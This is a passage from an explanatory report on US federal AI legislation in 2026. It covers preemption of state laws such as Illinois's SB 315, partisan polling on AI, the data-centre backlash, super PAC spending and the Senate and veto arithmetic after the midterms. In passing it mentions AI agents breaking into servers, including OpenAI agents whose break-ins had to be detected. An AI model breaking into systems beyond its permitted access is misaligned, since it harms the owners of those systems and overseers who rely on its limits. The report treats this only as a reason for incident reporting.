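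The bill expressly preserves several kinds of state law, including laws that apply to businesses generally, rules for companies and people who use AI, and protections for minors. Utah could therefore have kept the child protection plans in HB 286 but not its safety plans or incident reports. The three preempted subjects also don't include whistleblower protections or a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. A state might therefore be free to require a shutdown mechanism, but not a report on whether it works.

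The preemption in Section 9(b) applies more broadly than the bill's federal duties. Those duties apply only above the bill's computing threshold, but the preemption protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. If a company trained a dangerous biology model with half the threshold amount of computing, the bill would not require an audit, and no state could require one to check for catastrophic risk.

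On November 19 Trahan published a new summary that changed the clause to floor preemption, meaning the federal law would override only state laws that were less protective. She had not released a full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### One state audit under four proposals

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits. Suppose it is in force and covers a company that earns $1 billion a year and has spent $3 billion on AI over three years. Whether the company must still comply with SB 315 depends on which federal proposal becomes law.

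| Proposal | Illinois's audit requirement | Federal audit |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium of 2025, as first proposed | Unenforceable for ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Probably unenforceable for three years | Every six months, starting within a year |
| FRONTIER Act, Section 9(b), July 2026 | Probably unenforceable, with no end date | Every year, starting within a year |
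| Trahan's floor, November 2026 | Enforceable if it protects the public more than the federal rule | Depends on the text she releases |

Illinois's best argument under Section 9(b) would be that its audit requirement is not a "new" obligation, because the state passed the law before Congress acted. The bill doesn't define "new," but Illinois would probably lose. The bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such laws, and a ban on enforcement makes most sense if it covers laws already on the books. The July summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office also names SB 315 as one of the laws the clause targets.

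The company would then not be required to undergo any audit for a while. Section 9(b) would take effect when the President signed the bill, so Illinois would have to stop enforcing its audit requirement immediately, but the company would have up to a year to arrange its first federal audit. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that keeps state audits in place until the federal ones begin. In the meantime, Illinois could refuse to buy AI from any developer that had not passed an audit, because the bill lets states set rules for their own purchases. The state's attorney general could later help enforce the federal audit requirement, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

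A federal floor would avoid the gap, but someone would have to decide which law protects people more. Suppose Illinois allowed two years between audits but made companies publish the full results, while the federal law required yearly audits and allowed redactions. Illinois could keep its disclosure rule while companies followed the federal schedule only if a court compared the laws one requirement at a time instead of as a whole. Federal health privacy rules already set roughly this kind of floor. States can generally enforce "more stringent" rules, so hospitals in different states follow different rules above a common minimum.

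Companies that want one rulebook would get little from a floor, since any state could still go further. A floor would help them most in states with weak laws, where they had the least reason to complain. Trahan's change answers the safety groups' main objection, but it removes much of what Republicans and the industry stood to gain from accepting federal audits. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by December 1, according to Lau and colleagues, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

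## Voters, the midterm elections and the votes in the next Congress

Trahan could consider going ahead without Obernolte because Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. Many Democrats took the result as a demand to regulate AI. Polls partly support that view, since most voters in both parties wanted stricter rules. But people also voted on prices, the war with Iran and data centers. From January, Democrats will still need a few Republican senators to pass a law and many more Republicans to override a veto.

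### Whether voters divide as their leaders do

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The poll began on September 24, ten days after Trump called the alarm about AI a hoax. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 54 percent of Republicans still said AI was moving too fast, as did 76 percent of Democrats.

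Republican and Democratic voters disagree more on some questions about AI than on others. Majorities of both want more regulation, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* and a Reuters/Ipsos poll described in CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. They disagree more about whether AI is good for society, the subject of an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) shows that they also differ on how much American leadership matters.

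| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 76% | 54% |
| AI should be strictly regulated because of its risks | Rutgers, July 5–August 1; 5,154 adults | 62% | 57% |
| Support stricter government regulation | Reuters/Ipsos, six days ending October 5; registered voters | 80% | 61% |
| AI is bad for society | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 63% | 47% |
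| There is a high risk that AI's growth leads to human extinction | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 40% | 24% |
| It is extremely or very important that the US leads in AI | Pew Research Center, June 22–28; 3,488 adults | 34% | 54% |

Republican voters therefore fall between Democratic voters and Trump. They care more than Democrats about leading the world and worry less about extinction, but most of them want rules that Trump says the country doesn't need. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, a third of Republicans said his administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, or at all.

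Neither party has won much trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither. Republicans led by 42 to 40 percent, within the margin of error, in a New York Times/Siena poll released on September 15, according to World Journal's *紐時民調：選民對處理AI議題信任度 共和黨領先民主黨*. AI was the only issue on which they led in that poll. In April, a Fox News poll had found Democrats ahead by 51 to 46 percent. Both parties' figures are lower in the AP-NORC poll partly because many people chose "neither."

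### Before and after Trump's posts

The split between the parties began before Trump's posts of September 14. Pew has asked Americans since 2021 whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI's growing use in daily life. In 2023, 59 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited. By June 2026, the share had fallen to 49 percent among Republicans and risen to 56 percent among Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, who grew more worried, and conservative Republicans, who grew less worried. Rutgers found a similar reversal between late 2024 and August 2026. The share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent, while the Republican share rose from 45 to 56 percent.

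One explanation is that people judge AI partly by who is in the White House. Republicans were more worried than Democrats in every Pew survey from 2021 to 2024, when Biden was President. The parties were level in 2025, after Trump returned, and Democrats were more worried in 2026. But Democrats also had a reason to worry that was unconnected with Trump. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58 percent in 2024 to 75 percent in 2026, while Republicans' expectations hardly moved.

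It is harder to tell whether the September posts changed any minds, because none of these pollsters asked Republicans the same question just before and just after them. Reuters/Ipsos came closest, though without a party breakdown. In its August poll, 36 percent of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, compared with 39 percent in a poll that ended on September 20. With about 1,300 people in each sample, a three-point change could easily be due to chance. In October, 62 percent of voters said AI could get out of control and threaten humanity's future, roughly the same as in August 2025. These figures suggest that neither Coxon's warning nor Trump's denial changed public opinion much.

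One comparison between polls hints that Republicans followed Trump. In a Fox News survey of 1,004 registered voters that ended on March 2, 58 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 52 percent of all voters. By October, Republicans were less likely than other Americans to see a high risk of extinction. But losing control and going extinct are different outcomes, and a person can be very concerned about something unlikely. Republican support for regulation also looks no lower in the October poll than in the summer one, though the two polls used different questions and samples.

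### When a poll mentions China

Johnson asks voters to accept fewer rules to protect the American lead. Most people choose safety when pollsters offer them a similar choice. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 73 percent of 1,277 adults said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23 percent said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, eight in ten preferred a careful approach over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

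These questions favor safety, because few people will say they oppose developing something responsibly. Their wording also implies that the two goals conflict, which Thune, for example, denies. In April, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters a question less favorable to safety, about stricter rules that might cede the lead to China. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* that a majority still chose the rules, and that more Republicans supported them than opposed them.

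However, most of the 2,051 adults in a CBS News/YouGov poll taken from September 16 to 18 thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). The most popular course was to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Many people evidently want both to slow down and to stay ahead. A one-month test might allow both, but a long halt by American companies alone probably would not. None of these polls asked people to choose between the two, so they provide little evidence of whether the public would support the Sanders-Casar pause.

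In Pew's June survey, 36 percent said China was more advanced in AI and only 12 percent said the United States was, although evaluators that year put American models several months ahead. Even among Republicans, 30 percent named China and 17 percent named the United States. Johnson's warning that the United States could lose its edge may therefore have little effect on people who don't think the country is ahead.

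### Data centers and frontier AI are different issues

A person can oppose a data center without having any view on how companies should test their models. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 percent opposed data centers in their communities, including 76 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans. Asked to explain in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent the cost of utilities, while 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry.

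The two concerns overlap. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good also oppose having a data center nearby, while those who expect it to help are more open to one. Congress can still respond to one concern and ignore the other, as the House did in September when it passed the Ratepayer Protection Act and left Washington without voting on model safety.

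Many places voted directly on data centers. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count of 41 local measures in ten states, more than half of them in Ohio. Opponents of the industry lost only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Other trackers had different totals, and some results were still pending. The measures included bans, temporary moratoriums on construction and limits on energy use. They may change where companies build, but none would require a company to report that its model had broken into someone's servers.

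### The super PACs

Two networks of super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on federal elections, opposed each other over AI regulation. Leading the Future wants light federal rules in place of state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It had raised $125 million by late September, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Public First wants stricter oversight, and its backers include Dario Amodei. The spending figures and election results in the table come mostly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report published soon after the election.

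| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliate for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Affiliate for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Primary of Alex Bores, author of New York's AI law | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

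Anthropic's link to Public First is less direct than press reports often suggested by calling it the company's super PAC. Early in 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that passes money to the super PACs. The company barred the nonprofit from using that money to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Public First Action had raised $80 million by late September, half of it from Anthropic, Scripps News reported. It is unclear whether Anthropic put the same restriction on its later gifts.

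Public First Action is a nonprofit, so it doesn't have to name its donors. Transformer examined the filings for *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* and found that the group had moved at least $5.5 million from donors other than Anthropic into the super PACs. The secrecy is awkward for a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI issue. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, can also hide its donors, but Transformer had not found it sending money to super PACs at that time.

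### What the money bought

Leading the Future's candidates won more often, mainly because it backed many who were already likely to win. These candidates had little record on AI. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an Intercept analysis that found the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries. Only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

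Leading the Future often lost when it took risks. It spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina. Two other candidates it backed, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, also lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of AI companies, spent against Flint. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that several Republicans backed by Public First's network also lost.

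Alex Bores lost a Manhattan primary in June, which seemed to show how dangerous it was for politicians to regulate AI companies. Money alone doesn't explain his defeat, because Public First spent almost twice as much to help him as Leading the Future spent to stop him. Leading the Future also lost support because of the race. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote other state AI laws, won House seats with Public First's help.

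Neither AI-funded network campaigned much on AI. One network's ad praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies, and the other's quoted Trump's praise of a Utah Republican, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed': AI giants are funding ad wars* (2026). A win by a candidate they backed is therefore poor evidence of what voters thought about AI rules.

Donors did not always get the positions they wanted. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governorship, and he then came out in favor of state AI rules. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails." Lawmakers may now fear voters more than donors, as the former Biden adviser Alex Jacquez argued. Still, donations can buy access, and a group needs far fewer allies to block a bill than to pass one.

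### Why 56 percent is not a mandate for a bill

According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. The House figures are from December 1 and don't include three of the 435 seats. In NBC's exit poll, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial factor in their vote for Congress, and 33 percent called them a major one. Two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good.

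The 56 percent figure combines two issues, and reports describe them differently. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* treats the answers as being about data centers alone. A voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of extinction could both have answered "crucial." Voters could also name several major factors, so the answer doesn't show that AI decided their votes. In a pre-election poll in Wisconsin, data centers ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

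A President's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were furious about rising prices and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out. This makes it hard to believe the claim to Reuters by Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. In the August survey, opponents of data centers were more likely to support Democrats even after accounting for party and ideology. This suggests that the issue helped Democrats, but it can't show by how much, and most Republicans who opposed data centers still voted Republican.

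Democratic winners also promised different things. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, ran on a pause in frontier research. McAdams wants guardrails "to make sure this technology happens carefully." Someone who voted for either of them did not choose between Obernolte's bill and Sanders's. Taken with the earlier polls, the result is good evidence that voters want Congress to regulate AI, and members of both parties now have more reason to fear doing nothing. But they can't learn from it which developers to cover or whether to override state laws.

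### How many Republicans a bill needs

The following figures are based on the reported margins, assuming every member votes and every Democrat supports a bill. The Democratic totals include independents who caucus with the party, such as Sanders.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | At least 259 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
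| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |

If Democrats won all three missing House seats, they would need 28 House Republicans to override a veto. In an ordinary House vote, they could lose the votes of 41 Democrats and still pass a bill without Republican votes.

If every Democrat supported an AI bill, it would still need four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. Hawley, Britt and Lankford have all sponsored AI bills, and Thune and Cruz were negotiating one in September, but they want different laws. Each Democrat who votes no also has to be replaced by another Republican, so if five Democrats rejected a bill because it overrode state laws, its supporters would need nine Republicans. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the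 Senate." Democrats could change that rule by majority vote, but they would still face the president's veto.

An override is much less likely. It would require a quarter of the Republican senators and about 18 percent of the Republican representatives to vote against their President. The FRONTIER Act had only 11 cosponsors across both parties in mid-November. In Trump's first term, Congress overrode one of his ten vetoes, on the annual defense bill, which many Republicans thought they had to pass. An AI safety law would probably have its best chance of surviving a veto if it were part of a bill like that.

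### Plans for January 2027

The new majorities can do some things without Republican votes or Trump's signature. Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, will decide which bills reach the House floor, as Johnson did in September. Committees can hold hearings and subpoena the companies. On election night, Sen. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, joked that printing all the subpoenas would take "new forests," according to Lau and colleagues. Hearings could give Congress information that no current law requires developers to report, such as how long OpenAI took to find each break-in by its agents.

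Democrats have not agreed on who should write the law. Sen. John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee on AI and asked both candidates for Senate Democratic leader to provide a "day one plan," according to an AP report published by WFTV. Sen. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Schumer for the post, wanted a joint committee with members from both chambers. Ron Wyden, who is due to lead the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first, and Sanders did not commit himself. Schumer, whom Democrats reelected on December 1, had not said what he thought of the idea.

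In the House, Jeffries declined in October to rule out a select panel. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their own authority, Semafor reported. There is also a practical objection, which is that select committees can often investigate but not send bills to the floor. The House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, created in 2023, works this way. If an AI committee had the same limits, the existing committees would still have to approve any bill. The new committee would also need time to hire staff. It would help most with investigations that cross several committees' subjects.

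Schumer's spokeswoman promised "comprehensive legislation" that would address risks to national security, workers and consumers while keeping the country at the forefront of innovation. A bill this broad could attract many Democrats, but each added subject gives someone another reason to oppose it. Wiener's agenda is more specific. According to Crowell & Moring, he wants independently verified safety standards, fines for companies that violate them and whistleblower protections.

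House members have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. Its more than two dozen members plan to help write bills. After an AI incident, they want to use their contacts in industry and intelligence to find out quickly what happened. A caucus cannot compel a company to answer, so it will depend on cooperation or on a committee willing to issue a subpoena.

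Cruz opposes a new AI committee, saying that taking the subject away from existing ones "makes no sense." But he said he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress. He has influence with Republicans who would never follow Hawley or Sanders, but he will have less say over a bill's text because his party is losing control of the Commerce Committee. Cantwell, who leads the committee's Democrats, wants stronger testing than he does.

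By early December, Trump had not publicly said he would veto any particular AI safety bill, but AP reported that he was still resisting anything that might hold the industry back. In March, his administration had asked Congress for a national AI law, with a framework covering children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats align their proposals with that framework. Trump might sign a law on those subjects, but it would not necessarily require any testing of frontier models. Democrats could also offer him the national rule displacing state laws that he has wanted since 2025, in exchange for audits and incident reports. They need four Republican votes in the Senate, and would need another for each Democrat who refused that trade.
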